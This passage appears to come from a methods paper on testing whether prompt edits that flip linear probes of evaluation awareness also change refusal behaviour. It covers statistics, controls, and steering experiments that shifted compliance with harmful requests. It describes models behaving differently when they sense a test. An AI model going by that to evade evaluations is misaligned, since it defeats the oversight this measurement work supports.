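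The flip rate also needs more data than the mean shift. The researchers ran each condition 20 times. In pilot runs, the shift had a standard deviation of about 2 to 3 percentage points in the conditions that moved the model most, so 20 runs estimate the mean to within 1.0 to 1.4 points. A flip rate of 50% from 20 runs has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70%. The researchers therefore made the mean shift their main outcome. This works because each response states a probability. Refusals don't, so measuring how often a model refuses takes many responses to the same prompt.

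In the main experiment, the model could see its first answer when it gave the second, and the caregiver sentence increased GPT-5-mini's recommendations of B by 81 percentage points. When the researchers asked the second question in a fresh conversation, the increase was 2.5 points. A search over edits normally sends the original and edited prompts separately, so the fresh conversation is the closer comparison.

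A model's answers also flip more often when it starts near its decision boundary. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven models short moral dilemmas, had a user dispute the answer, and asked for the verdict again. For each item, they measured the effect as the share of verdicts that changed minus the share that changed in a matched conversation without the objection. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on items where a model's own answers had varied than on items it always answered the same way. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten items nearest its boundary and 26 points over all 240. A single flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many borderline inputs the sample contains. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found the same pattern with altered French test questions, where correct answers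 became wrong most often if the model had only narrowly preferred them.

An average can hide changes in behaviour, because changes in opposite directions cancel. *perturber* (2026) swapped easily confused words in science questions. Net accuracy hardly changed on any of the models, yet around fifty answers changed on each. It therefore makes sense to report the mean shift in behaviour, the share of inputs that moved in each direction, and how far the probe's score was from its threshold before the edit.

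### Ranking the edits to one prompt

A search chooses among edits to the same prompt, so the most relevant comparison is whether the edits that raise the score more also change the behaviour more. Suppose a prompt has k candidate edits. The researcher ranks them by score change and again by change in behaviour rate, and calls the gap between edit j's two ranks d_j. If there are no ties, the rank correlation for that prompt is

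ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_j² / [k(k² − 1)],

which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Averaging ρ over prompts gives a simple within-prompt rank correlation.

Pooling edits across prompts can give the correlation the wrong sign. Suppose three edits to prompt A raise the score by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the refusal rate by 30, 20 and 10 points. Three edits to prompt B raise the score by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the refusal rate by 60, 50 and 40 points. Within each prompt ρ is −1, so the search would pick the least effective edit both times. Across all six edits ρ is 0.54, because the edits to prompt B raise both the score and the refusal rate more than the edits to prompt A do. Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, define a separate measure for each level and show that the pooled correlation is approximately a weighted sum of the two.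 Their within-cluster measure is more general than an average of each cluster's correlation, but it serves the same purpose.

A practical drawback of the within-prompt correlation is that it requires behaviour rates for edits that the search rejected. Using a sample of prompts reduces the number of responses needed. Measuring 50 prompts and seven rewrites of each, with 30 responses apiece, takes 12,000 responses, about half as many as measuring the original and selected versions of all 371 role-plays in the rewriting study. With only seven edits, the correlation for one prompt is very noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.41 if there is no relationship. The average over 50 prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.06.

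Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) propose a closely related measure, order-faithfulness, in *LIBERTy*. Their benchmark tests methods that estimate how much changing one concept, such as a job applicant's education, would affect a model's prediction. They wrote an explicit causal model for each type of text and had GPT-4o write the text from it. To make a changed version, they altered one concept, used the causal model to update any others that depended on it, and had GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same author persona and template. They then found the actual effect by comparing the predictions of the model being explained on the two versions.

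Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly ranks the effects of two concept changes to the same text, with a comparison for each class the model can predict. For a single outcome without ties, this share is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, and a random ordering scores 0.5 on average. For input edits, the probe's score change would replace the estimated effect. Suppose three edits raise the score by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the refusal rate by 5, 20 and 0 percentage points. The score changes rank two of the three pairs correctly, so the probe's order-faithfulness is 0.67, even though the edit that raises the score most isn't the one that raises the refusal rate most.

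Toker and colleagues also measured error distance, how far the estimated effects are from the actual ones. Methods with similar error distances can differ in order-faithfulness. When the explained model was GPT-4o, a method that generated altered texts had an error distance of 0.58 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49, while a method that looked up similar existing texts had 0.59 and 0.64. Order-faithfulness is the more natural measure for a probe, because a probe's score has no units that can be compared with a refusal rate.

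Across all models and datasets, the best method had an order-faithfulness of 0.74. The method most like a linear probe erases linearly encoded information about a concept from the activations. It scored 0.46, no better than a random ordering, but the researchers could test it only on open models and one disease-diagnosis dataset. None of the methods involved edits that a probe had selected.

A high order-faithfulness doesn't guarantee a good search, because the measure weights every pair equally while a search uses only the top edit. If a probe ranks the least effective of seven edits first and orders the other six perfectly, it gets 15 of the 21 pairs right. That is an order-faithfulness of 0.71, which would be close to the best in the benchmark, but the search would pick the worst edit every time.

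Rankings also don't reflect the size of a change, so a probe can order the edits perfectly even when the largest change in behaviour is 2 points. Emneby and colleagues avoid this in some of their tests of activation edits by plotting the change in a network's output against the change the edit should have produced. A slope near 1 means the edit had its full effect, and a slope near 0 means it had almost none. Their unpenalised probe had little effect in this test too, although it recovered the underlying quantities almost perfectly. Text edits usually have no such prediction, so researchers have to report the size of the behaviour change directly.

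### Why the correlation is weaker among selected edits

Many researchers will have behaviour rates only for the original and selected prompts. They can still correlate the score gain with the behaviour change across prompts, but the correlation will usually be lower than it would be over all the candidate edits, because selecting only high scorers reduces the variation in the score.

Psychologists call this range restriction. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* describes the simplest form, in which a university admits applicants by their test scores. It then has scores for every applicant but results only for those it admitted. A probe-guided search is missing data in the same way, because it scores all seven rewrites but records the model's behaviour on only one.

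If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation among selected cases is

r_s = r·v / √(1 − r² + r²v²),

where r is the correlation among all cases and v is the standard deviation of the score among selected cases divided by that among all cases. In the earlier invented search, where the score change was the sum of a concept change and a larger error, r was 0.45. For the best of seven normally distributed scores v is 0.63, so the correlation falls to 0.30. For the best of 100, v is 0.43 and the correlation is 0.21. The relationship between score and concept is the same for every edit in this example, so the whole drop comes from the narrower range.

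*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt criticised people for judging an entrance examination by how well it ranked only the admitted candidates. In a more recent example without selection, *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* compared a new sensor with a reference device in healthy young adults, whose blood oxygen after exercise ranged only from 96% to 99%. With so little variation, the correlation could be near zero even if the two devices agreed closely, and changing one of the 20 readings shifted it noticeably.

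Because the search has already scored every candidate, a researcher can calculate v and solve the formula for r without new measurements. But the correction assumes that the linear relationship holds up to the highest scores, and extremal Goodhart effects break that assumption. A low correlation among selected edits could be an artefact of the narrow range of scores, or the probe may be less informative at high scores. Measuring behaviour on a few rejected edits is the most direct way to tell which.

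Xiong and colleagues found more behaviour change at larger score gains. They saw this trend among selected rewrites alone, where range restriction makes it harder to detect, and this counts slightly in their favour. It doesn't answer the objection that drastic rewrites may also have changed the task. Concordance needs no correction for range restriction, because it is a rate among the selected edits only.

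### Sampling error

If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, two responses to the unedited prompt will differ in whether they refuse with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. Half of those differences will be in the predicted direction, so a study that took one response before and one after each edit would find the predicted behaviour change in 21% of such prompts even if the edits did nothing.

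Sampling more responses helps, but adding only a few makes little difference. The table shows how often an edit with no effect would appear to raise a 30% refusal rate by at least 20 percentage points.

| Responses to each version | Chance of an apparent rise of 20 points or more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 30 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.1% |

Ten responses do no better than one because two extra refusals are then enough to pass the threshold. Karvonen and colleagues protect against this by accepting changes of at least 50 points and rejecting those of 15 or less. With 30 responses to each version, an ineffective edit to this prompt would fall between those cutoffs about a fifth of the time and would almost never reach 50 points. However, the rule leaves some flips unclassified, so concordance can't be calculated over all of them.

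Setting the temperature to 0, as Xiong and colleagues did, removes most of the randomness, but it gives a single response rather than a refusal rate. If a model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply, a trivial edit can reverse that response while changing the refusal rate by only a percentage point or two.

Repeated runs of a more complicated system can differ much more than two responses to one prompt do. In *AutoOnboarder* (2026), a language-model agent learns to process forms and decides whether to submit each case or halt. Across three repeats of the learning stage, it submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the same 39 valid cases. *AutoOnboarder* warns that the variance of an overall score understates how many individual cases change.

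Noise in the behaviour rates also weakens correlations. With 30 responses to each version and a refusal rate near 30%, the measured change has a random error of about 12 percentage points. If the true changes vary between edits with a standard deviation of 15 points, a perfect correlation would be measured as about 0.79. Repeating an experiment under identical conditions can also make an effect look more stable than it is. *PRISM* (2026) altered the instructions to a language-model judge and measured how the scores changed. The changes correlated at 0.68 between repeats that kept the candidates in the same order, and at 0.32 between different orders.

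The number of inputs adds its own uncertainty. For a proportion p out of m cases, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/(2m) ± z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It works better than the textbook p ± 1.96 standard errors when m is small or p is close to 0 or 1. If 4 of 40 flips are concordant, the estimate is 10% and the interval runs from about 4% to 23%. Were all 40 prompts like the one above, with 30 responses and a 20-point threshold, two or three of them would count as concordant by chance alone. Four is hardly distinguishable from that. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side would take roughly 140 flips.

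Differences between groups are harder still to estimate. In the study of 200 inputs, the difference was zero, but the group whose verdicts didn't flip had only 20 members. Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals of two proportions into an interval for their difference, and *A necessity check for linear safety probes* recommends it for changes in behaviour rate. Here it gives an interval from −22 to +11 percentage points. The sample shows no sign that a flip is informative about behaviour, but it can't rule out a moderate relationship. Searching harder for edits that flip the verdict would make the estimate less precise, because it would shrink the group of 20.

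All of these intervals assume that the inputs are independent, but seven rewrites of one prompt are not, and neither are 50 prompts written from one template. Huang and Zhang handle this for their moral dilemmas with a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw whole items at random with replacement, recalculate the result each time, and use the spread of the results as the interval. The same approach works for edits if the researcher draws whole prompts, or whole templates, along with all their edits and responses.

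## Controls that separate a real effect from a gamed probe

Kappa and the other measures of agreement don't show what caused a probe flip or a behaviour change. An experimenter can find that out by repeating the measurements without one part of the search, such as the edit or the selection by the probe, and seeing how much of the result remains.

### Measuring the same prompt twice

The easiest control is to run every original prompt a second time with no edit. Any change between the two runs is measurement noise, and a real edit has to produce a larger change than that.

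A probe can give different verdicts on an unchanged prompt because activations vary slightly between runs. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on how many prompts they handle at once (the batch size). They round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often this changes a verdict. The probes used the activations of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to detect positive film reviews or spam text messages, and classified the same examples in pairs of runs. The table shows the share of verdicts that flipped between runs that differed only in batch size (4, 8 or 16).

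| Number format | Last token of the prompt | 20th generated token |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 (32 bits) | 0% | 0% |
| fp16 (16 bits) | 0.02% | 0.63% |
| bf16 (16 bits, less precise than fp16) | 0.14% | 3.63% |

The higher figures at the 20th token come almost entirely from changes in the text. In bf16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of examples and the 20th for 25%. Across all pairs of runs, including those that differed in number format, verdicts at the 20th token flipped on 12.9% of examples whose text had diverged and on 0.15% of the rest. Comparing the two runs' accuracy would have hidden most of these flips. Accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 percentage points while 2.76% of verdicts changed, because flips in the two directions nearly cancelled.

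A search over prompt edits normally uses the probe on the prompt, where the floor from bf16 rounding is about one flip in 700. At that rate, rounding would cause about half a flip across the 371 role-plays in the rewriting study. Xiong and colleagues' rewrites produced 43, so rounding is very unlikely to explain them. The floor could be higher for other probes, because Khatri's two tasks are fairly easy and concepts that leave more examples close to the boundary should be more sensitive. The larger floor applies when a probe takes the model's own response as input, unless the researcher uses fp32 or runs the probe on a fixed copy of the response.

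Repeat runs matter more for behaviour. The changes in generated text show that a model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature 0. In a study that compares one temperature-0 response before each edit with one after, a second run over the original prompts shows how many labels change without an edit. In a study that estimates behaviour rates, a second batch of responses to each original prompt serves the same purpose. By the earlier calculation, if each prompt has a 30% refusal rate and each batch has 30 responses, about 6% of comparisons between the two batches would show a 20-point rise with no edit.

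### Placebo edits

A model may also react to almost any rewording. A placebo edit tests for this by changing about as much text as the real edit while leaving the concept unchanged. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tests whether language models that review papers notice damage to a paper's argument. For comparison, it also makes neutral edits to 40% of a paper's paragraphs, changing active sentences to passive or American spelling to British. One of the researchers read ten edited papers of each type to confirm that the content was the same.

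Some edits need to be compared with a sham edit of the same length in the same position. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) studies systems that retrieve documents before answering a question. When a system answers wrongly, adding a supporting passage to the prompt might help because of the passage's content or only because the prompt is longer. Compared with matched sham edits, adding support had an effect of 0.22 over 382 failures (95% interval 0.18 to 0.27). According to the paper, this establishes that the edit's content affects behaviour but doesn't identify the internal mechanism.

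Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, applied placebos to probe scores. Klein measured how strongly a probe for one concept, the target, responds to a different attribute, the nuisance, that accompanied it in the training data. In one setting, the target is a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service and the nuisance is their opinion of its food. In another, the target is whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance is the person's gender. In the other two, the target is the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and the nuisance is either negation words or first-person wording. The edits change only the nuisance. For example, a language model swaps the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in a biography, or replaces "doesn't work" with "fails" in a review.

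Klein's measure of nuisance sensitivity is

(average change in score when only the nuisance changes) / (average difference in score between the two target classes).

The change counts as positive if it goes in the direction the training data would suggest. A value of 0 means no net response, and 1 means the nuisance edit moves the score as far as a change of target class would. The placebos, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, had a median absolute effect between 0.01 and 0.06 on this scale, so a sensitivity of 0.4 is far above the placebo effect.

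The floor is less reliable for the restaurant reviews because people rewrote those by hand, and Klein acknowledges that the synonym swaps were smaller than their edits. Automatic limits can keep placebos and real edits closer in size. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) accepts a rewrite only if it has between 0.75 and 1.30 times as many words as the original. But length alone is a weak check. Xiong and colleagues' selected rewrites were only 6% shorter than the originals on average, yet they turned a labelled scene into a single paragraph in another voice. A suitable placebo for them would reword every sentence but keep the labels, the role and the final question.

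If the real edits have no more effect than the placebos, the model is probably responding to rewording in general. If they have more effect, the experimenter still has to find out whether using the probe to select edits contributed anything, and whether the edits changed something besides the concept.

### Random edits from the same generator

The rewriter's instructions can produce edits that change the model's behaviour even without selection by probe score. To measure this, the experimenter picks one of each prompt's candidate edits at random and tests it the same way as the selected edit. The difference in behaviour between the original prompt and the random edit is the effect of the instructions, and the difference between the random edit and the selected edit is the effect of selecting by probe score.

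Suppose random rewrites raise a refusal rate from 12% to 24%, and selected ones raise it to 25%. Even if the selected rewrites flipped the probe four times as often as the random ones, almost all the extra refusals would be due to the instructions. Xiong and colleagues took one response per prompt from each of six models, so this control would require only 371 × 6 = 2,226 more responses and no new rewrites.

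The random draw must include the edit that the probe selected. Leaving it out would compare the selected edit with a group that scores below average. A fair comparison should also exclude prompts for which the search kept the original.

If edits selected by the probe's score change behaviour more than random edits do, the score contains some information about behaviour, but that information may not concern the concept the probe is meant to detect. The highest-scoring edits may also be the most drastic, or they may share a layout that affects both the probe and the model.

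### A held-out probe

When an edit is selected by its probe score, that score tends to overstate what the edit achieved. A held-out probe, which measures the same concept but was not used in the search, gives a second measurement.

How much it helps depends on whether the two probes make the same errors. In the invented search over seven edits, the winning edit gained an average of 1.51 points, with 0.30 from the concept and 1.21 from the probe's error. Suppose a held-out probe responds equally to the concept and has errors of the same size, with a correlation of r between the two probes' errors. Its average gain on the winning edits is

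0.30 + 1.21r.

When the held-out probe's errors are unrelated to the first probe's, its score gains 0.30, which correctly measures the change in the concept. With r = 0.5 it gains 0.91, about three times the correct value, and with r = 1 it has the same error as the first probe.

Training a second probe on another layer may not reduce r by much. Devbunova's standard probes, trained at different layers, each misclassified 94.3% to 94.6% of the recast user messages, so a held-out probe from another layer would have confirmed nearly every false flip. Her paired probes, whose training data separated format from context, misclassified only 4.8% to 7.2%.

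Klein's main result supports the same advice in other settings. Klein fitted linear probes by several methods at seven depths of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The nuisance matched the target in 90% of examples in one version of the training data, and in 50% in another, where nuisance and target were therefore unrelated. The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivity in Qwen among probes whose AUROC was within 0.01 of the best.

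| Target and nuisance | Trained with a 90% match | Trained with a 50% match |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service, opinion of food | 0.46 to 0.89 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Surgeon or nurse, gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | within 0.08 of zero |
| Review sentiment, first-person wording | 0.11 to 0.25 | within 0.08 of zero |
| Review sentiment, negation words | 0.03 to 0.12 | within 0.08 of zero |

For some probes in the first row, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class, so such an edit could flip the probe's verdict. Accuracy didn't identify the probes to avoid. Among reasonably accurate probes trained with the 90% match, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings and models.

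The two Amazon settings suggest that the training sample creates this dependence. Negation is ordinarily much more common in negative reviews than in positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both. When Klein made each cue match sentiment 90% of the time in the training samples, the probes became more sensitive to first-person wording (a median of 0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06). A cue with no natural connection to the concept can therefore mislead a probe if the training sample happens to link them.

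When no balanced training set is available, Klein suggests choosing the probe with the highest AUROC on examples where the target and nuisance disagree. For Qwen and the biographies, this lowered gender sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13 and reduced AUROC by 0.001. Including probes with the nuisance direction removed among the candidates lowered gender sensitivity to 0.03. Both methods require labels for the nuisance, so they protect only against cues the researcher has thought of.

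If the selecting probe flips and a well-designed held-out probe doesn't, the flip is probably specific to the selecting probe. If both flip, the concept may have changed, or both training sets may contain the same cue. A flip in both probes doesn't show that the model uses the concept, and Klein didn't measure the models' behaviour.

### An independent judge of the concept

A person or a language model can also read the two versions of a prompt and decide whether the concept changed. The judge shouldn't know the probe's scores or which version is the original.

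Klein had two language models judge each pair of texts, shown in random order, without saying which text was edited or which attribute should differ. An edit passed only if both judges found the nuisance changed and the target unchanged, with no drop in rated fluency and no other major change in meaning. For the Amazon reviews, Klein checked the nuisance with a word list instead, and also required the strength of the opinion to stay the same. The judges passed 93% of the gender edits but only 41% of the restaurant edits.

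The two judges' agreement on which edits to accept was low to moderate, with a kappa between 0.06 and 0.55 depending on the dataset and type of edit. Some of the low values reflect a difference in strictness. The 0.06 is for placebo edits to biographies, of which one judge accepted 97% and the other 60%. With those acceptance rates, kappa can't exceed about 0.09, even if the stricter judge never accepts an edit that the other rejects. For the negation edits, however, the maximum was about 0.30 and the observed kappa was 0.18, so the judges also disagreed about which edits were acceptable.

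Klein compared the two judges' combined verdict with existing human labels for the restaurant reviews. The judges rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the pairs they accepted were correct, but they also rejected half of the correct pairs. Klein then planted known errors in accepted edits to the other datasets. Both judges passed at most 10% of the reversed opinions, changed occupations and garbled sentences, but 52% to 88% of the small changes of fact.

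Those small changes matter in a study of behaviour because a model may react to a detail that a judge considers minor. However, Klein's conclusion didn't depend on the filter. Probes ranked similarly with and without it, though the restaurant edits appeared to have a larger effect without it, with sensitivities of 0.61 to 1.15 in Qwen. Using human judges doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, annotators disagreed on 40% of the edits to conclusions, partly because inserting a word such as "significant" can be read in two ways.

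The questions put to the judge matter at least as much as the choice of judge. Xiong and colleagues checked that each rewrite preserved the intent of the original, but a rewrite can pass that check even if it turns a line of dialogue into a request for advice. It would be better to ask the judge separately which version looks more like a test and whether both versions ask for the same kind of response. Even then, a language model judge may rely on the same shortcut as the probe and treat an exam-like layout as evidence of a test.

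### Selecting by behaviour and retesting the winners

A researcher who can generate enough responses can choose edits by their measured effect, without using a probe. Karvonen and colleagues did this in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme at the AI company Anthropic, with a method called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

CHIVE starts with 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. A language model looks for unexpected behaviour in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it in a single response. The question stays the same while an agent tests roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new responses to each. A separate model answers the question for every response. The results become claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour, which count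 as true or false by the 50-point and 15-point limits described earlier.

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims for the comparison mentioned earlier, in which tools that read activations didn't improve an agent's predictions. For claims about Gemma-3-27B, the agent had an AUROC of 0.814 when it saw only the transcript, and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it could also use one of three tools. Two other models tested as the agent did no better with tools, and one of them did much worse with two of the three tools.

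The comparison didn't include linear probes, and the agents saw activations only for the original transcript. A search compares the probe's scores before and after an edit. The agents couldn't make that comparison, so probes could still be useful for prediction. But one likely reason for the tools' failure also applies to probes. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's output identified the feature as the cause in only 3 of the 479 cases where it was. A probe score doesn't show that causal link either. In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until an experiment changes the prompt or the activations. They also note that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations.

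Choosing edits by behaviour also has a selection problem, because the winner tends to be an edit whose sampled responses were favourable by chance. Suppose we sample 30 responses to each of seven edits that have no effect on a prompt's 30% refusal rate. The best of the seven will appear to raise the rate by about 11 points on average. The chance that it appears to raise the rate by 20 points or more is 25%, compared with 6% for a single edit. If we then sample new responses to both the original and the winner, the chance of seeing a rise that large again is 6%, so about 1.5% of such prompts would show one both times.

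The 50-point rule in CHIVE makes false winners of this kind very rare. Karvonen and colleagues still reran each edit and kept the roughly 90% of claims that held up. They worked from a short description of each edit rather than its exact wording, so some claims may have failed because the edit was implemented differently. Another filter removed about 10% of claims because the edit had changed more than one thing. This filter reduces the risk of attributing an effect to the wrong feature, which selecting by behaviour alone can't do.

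The final test needs prompts that played no part in choosing the rewriter's instructions, the layer or the threshold. A researcher who adjusts these until the results look convincing has fitted the procedure to one set of inputs. Generating new responses to the same prompts removes the luck of sampling but doesn't correct for this fitting. Klein developed the instructions for the Amazon edits on 100 reviews for each nuisance, then froze them before a held-out check and the full run. A probe-guided search produces a separate edit for each prompt, so the researcher has to rerun the search on the new prompts using the frozen procedure.

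### Comparing the conditions

The controls are most informative when they all use the same prompts. In an invented study of 100 prompts, a rise of at least 20 percentage points in the refusal rate counts as a behaviour change.

| Condition | Selecting probe flips | Held-out probe flips | Behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original measured again | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Placebo edit | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Random rewrite | 19 | 17 | 24 |
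| Selected rewrite | 76 | 25 | 27 |

Selection added 57 flips of the first probe, 8 of the held-out probe and 3 behaviour changes, and those 3 are too few to distinguish from noise in a sample this size. The rewriter's instructions did affect behaviour, which changed on 24 prompts under random rewrites and on 9 under placebos. Most of the additional flips were errors the search had found in the first probe.

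Suppose instead that the held-out probe had flipped on 70 prompts after selection, again with 27 behaviour changes. If the judges saw the intended difference in those 70 prompts, the search would have changed the concept, and the model's refusals would depend on it little, if at all.

### A protocol

1. Before collecting results, write down the concept, the behaviour and the predicted direction of change. Fix the question for labelling responses, the thresholds for a flip and a behaviour change, the number of candidate edits, the number of responses and the rules for discarding an edit.
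2. Split the prompts into a development set and a test set, with all prompts from one template in the same set.
3. Train two probes on different texts. For the held-out probe, use data in which likely surface cues vary independently of the concept.
4. Use the development set to adjust the rewriter, the placebos and the judges' questions. Check the judges against human labels and planted errors, then freeze everything.
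5. For each test prompt, generate the candidate edits and a placebo of similar size. Draw one candidate at random, then let the first probe select the highest scorer.
6. Ask the judges whether the concept changed and whether the request stayed the same. Hide the scores from them, as well as which version is the original.
7. Sample 30 or more responses to the placebo, the random edit and the selected edit, and two separate batches of that size to the original. For 100 prompts this comes to 15,000 responses, compared with 24,000 for measuring the original and seven candidates. Whoever labels the responses shouldn't know the condition.
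8. Report both probes' flip rates and the rate of behaviour change in every condition, along with the concordance for the selected edits. Give the results with and without the edits that the judges rejected, and calculate intervals by resampling whole prompts or templates.
9. Before making a claim about any edit or group of prompts that stood out because of its behaviour, collect new responses to both the original and the edited versions.

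## What low concordance shows about causal features

Suppose selected edits flip a probe on 80% of prompts, and the model's behaviour changes on only 5% of those. With concordance this low, the flip rate doesn't support calling the concept a causal feature, meaning a feature that changes what the model does when it changes and everything else is held fixed. Low concordance doesn't show that the concept has no effect, though, because the edits may have changed the probe's score without changing the concept much.

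### Three claims that need separate evidence

Calling "this prompt looks like a test" a causal feature of refusals can mean three things. The text claim is that making a prompt look more like a test changes how often the model refuses. The representation claim is that the model's activations encode whether a prompt looks like a test. The pathway claim is that an edit changes refusals by changing w·h, the dot product of the probe's direction and the model's activations.

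How strong the evidence is on the text claim depends on how many flips came with a real change in the concept. In an invented example, behaviour changes in 2 of 40 flips. Noise alone would change behaviour 5% of the time. If the concept affects behaviour, a real change in the concept would change behaviour 60% of the time. The table compares the probability of this result with and without such an effect.

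| Share of flips with a real change in the concept | Expected concordance if the concept matters | Odds in favour of "no effect" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54.5% | over a billion to 1 |
| 50% | 32.5% | about 10,000 to 1 |
| 10% | 10.5% | about 2 to 1 |

Two behaviour changes in 40 edits are overwhelming evidence against the text claim if the edits nearly always changed the concept, but almost no evidence if they seldom did. Researchers can estimate how often the edits changed the concept by using a held-out probe and independent judges.

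The 60% matters as well, since a feature can have a strong effect on some prompts and none on others. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two small models trivia questions and then challenged their answers. When the first answer was right, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama-3.2-1B in 43.1%. A probe for whether the prompt contained a challenge was perfect in both models, with an AUROC of 1.000. If adding the challenge counts as the edit, that perfect probe would have a concordance of only about 42%, even though the challenges probably caused many of the switches. (There was no neutral follow-up message for comparison, so some switches could come from simply having to answer again.)

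The effect also varied by model. Qwen switched more often after plain doubt than after an emotional appeal (49.7% vs. 37.7%), while Llama switched more often after an emotional appeal (52.4% vs. 37.8%). Low concordance for one kind of edit in one model is therefore weak evidence about a different kind of edit or a different model.

Low concordance has almost no bearing on whether a model represents a concept, because a model can represent a concept without using it. The relevant evidence is whether a probe still detects the concept in data that separate it from surface cues. It is also unsafe to argue that an edit will have no effect because the activations show no sign of one. When Karvonen and colleagues gave an agent a tool that describes activations in words, most of the predictions that changed moved towards "no effect", whether the edit affected behaviour (82% of changes) or not (84%).

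Low concordance counts most strongly against the pathway claim. If refusals depend on w·h, an edit that moves w·h a long way should affect them whether it works through the concept or through a surface cue, so showing that the edits exploited a cue doesn't defend the claim. The claim can still be true only if the shift was too small to matter, the refusal rate was already near its minimum or maximum, the measurement missed the change, or the edit also altered something that cancelled the effect.

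### Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

Several explanations can account for the same low figure, and more than one may apply in a single study.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads a surface cue | Change the cue alone and the concept alone, and score both edits with a held-out probe trained on data where the two vary independently | The original probe follows the cue and the held-out probe follows the concept |
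| The model represents the concept but doesn't use it | Use edits that judges and a held-out probe confirm, then remove the concept from the activations as completely as possible | Behaviour stays the same both times |
| The probe reads a redundant copy | Remove the probe's direction, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat | New probes still find the concept, and behaviour changes only after removing all the directions together |
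| The edit is too weak | Strengthen the edit in steps | Behaviour starts to change well beyond the probe's threshold |
| Behaviour is already near 0% or 100% | Repeat the edits on prompts with rates in the middle of the range | The same kinds of edit change behaviour there |
| The measurement is noisy | Collect more responses and label them in a second way | Changes appear that the original measurement missed |

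When the behaviour rate is near 0% or 100%, an edit can affect the model but barely change the rate. Suppose an edit always raises the log-odds of a refusal, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1. A prompt with a 50% refusal rate goes to 73%, which passes a 20-point threshold. A prompt at 2% goes only to 5%, and one at 98% to just over 99%. Only the first counts as a behaviour change, even though the log-odds shift is the same in all three cases.

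Labelling errors can be just as damaging. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 models harmful requests with four kinds of added framing, such as a statement that the situation was real. Compliance changed significantly in 1 of the 140 combinations of model and framing when a keyword rule labelled the responses, and in 21 when a language model labelled them.

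A more sensitive label isn't necessarily a better one, though. Heidari and colleagues had a second judge rescore the responses for signs that a model knew it was being tested. For Olmo3-7B, the original judge found such signs in 3.2% of responses and the second in 57.6%. They read 80 responses, drawn from four models, that the second judge had scored highly and the first had scored zero. Only four of the 80 responses explicitly mentioned an evaluation.

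### Adding the direction: a test of sufficiency

Steering tests whether moving the activations along the probe's direction is enough to change behaviour, and in some cases it is. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) examined language-model agents that asked for input when they should have acted. In five model families, moving the activations along one probe direction at a single point in the network turned most of these questions into direct actions, including all 24 held-out cases for Phi-4. Moving them along random directions at the same point turned none.

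The probe in that study was better than chance from the start of the network, because the prompt's content is readable there. The direction influenced behaviour only from a later layer, which differed between model families. A failure to steer at one layer could therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong layer.

Steering can also work where a probe's score and the behaviour barely agree. In Qwen3-8B, Heidari and colleagues' probe predicted remarks about being tested no better than random directions. Yet steering towards "evaluation" raised the average awareness score by up to about 1.5 points on their scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way had little room to lower the score, which was already close to zero.

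That result should be discounted somewhat, because the shift of 1.5 is the largest across many layers and strengths, and at full strength the added vector was as long as an average activation. The paper describes random-direction baselines only for classification and correlation, so it isn't clear how much a random vector of the same length would have raised the score.

Nayan and colleagues compared their steering vector with random vectors. Their vector was the average difference between activations for test and deployment prompts, and they added it at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at once. The table gives the results at a strength of +0.8, which pushes the model towards "evaluation".

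| Task | Measure | Learned direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell tests from real conversations | Change in AUROC | −0.123 | +0.009 |
| Respond to 200 harmful requests | Change in share of successful requests | +7.5 points | −2.5 points |
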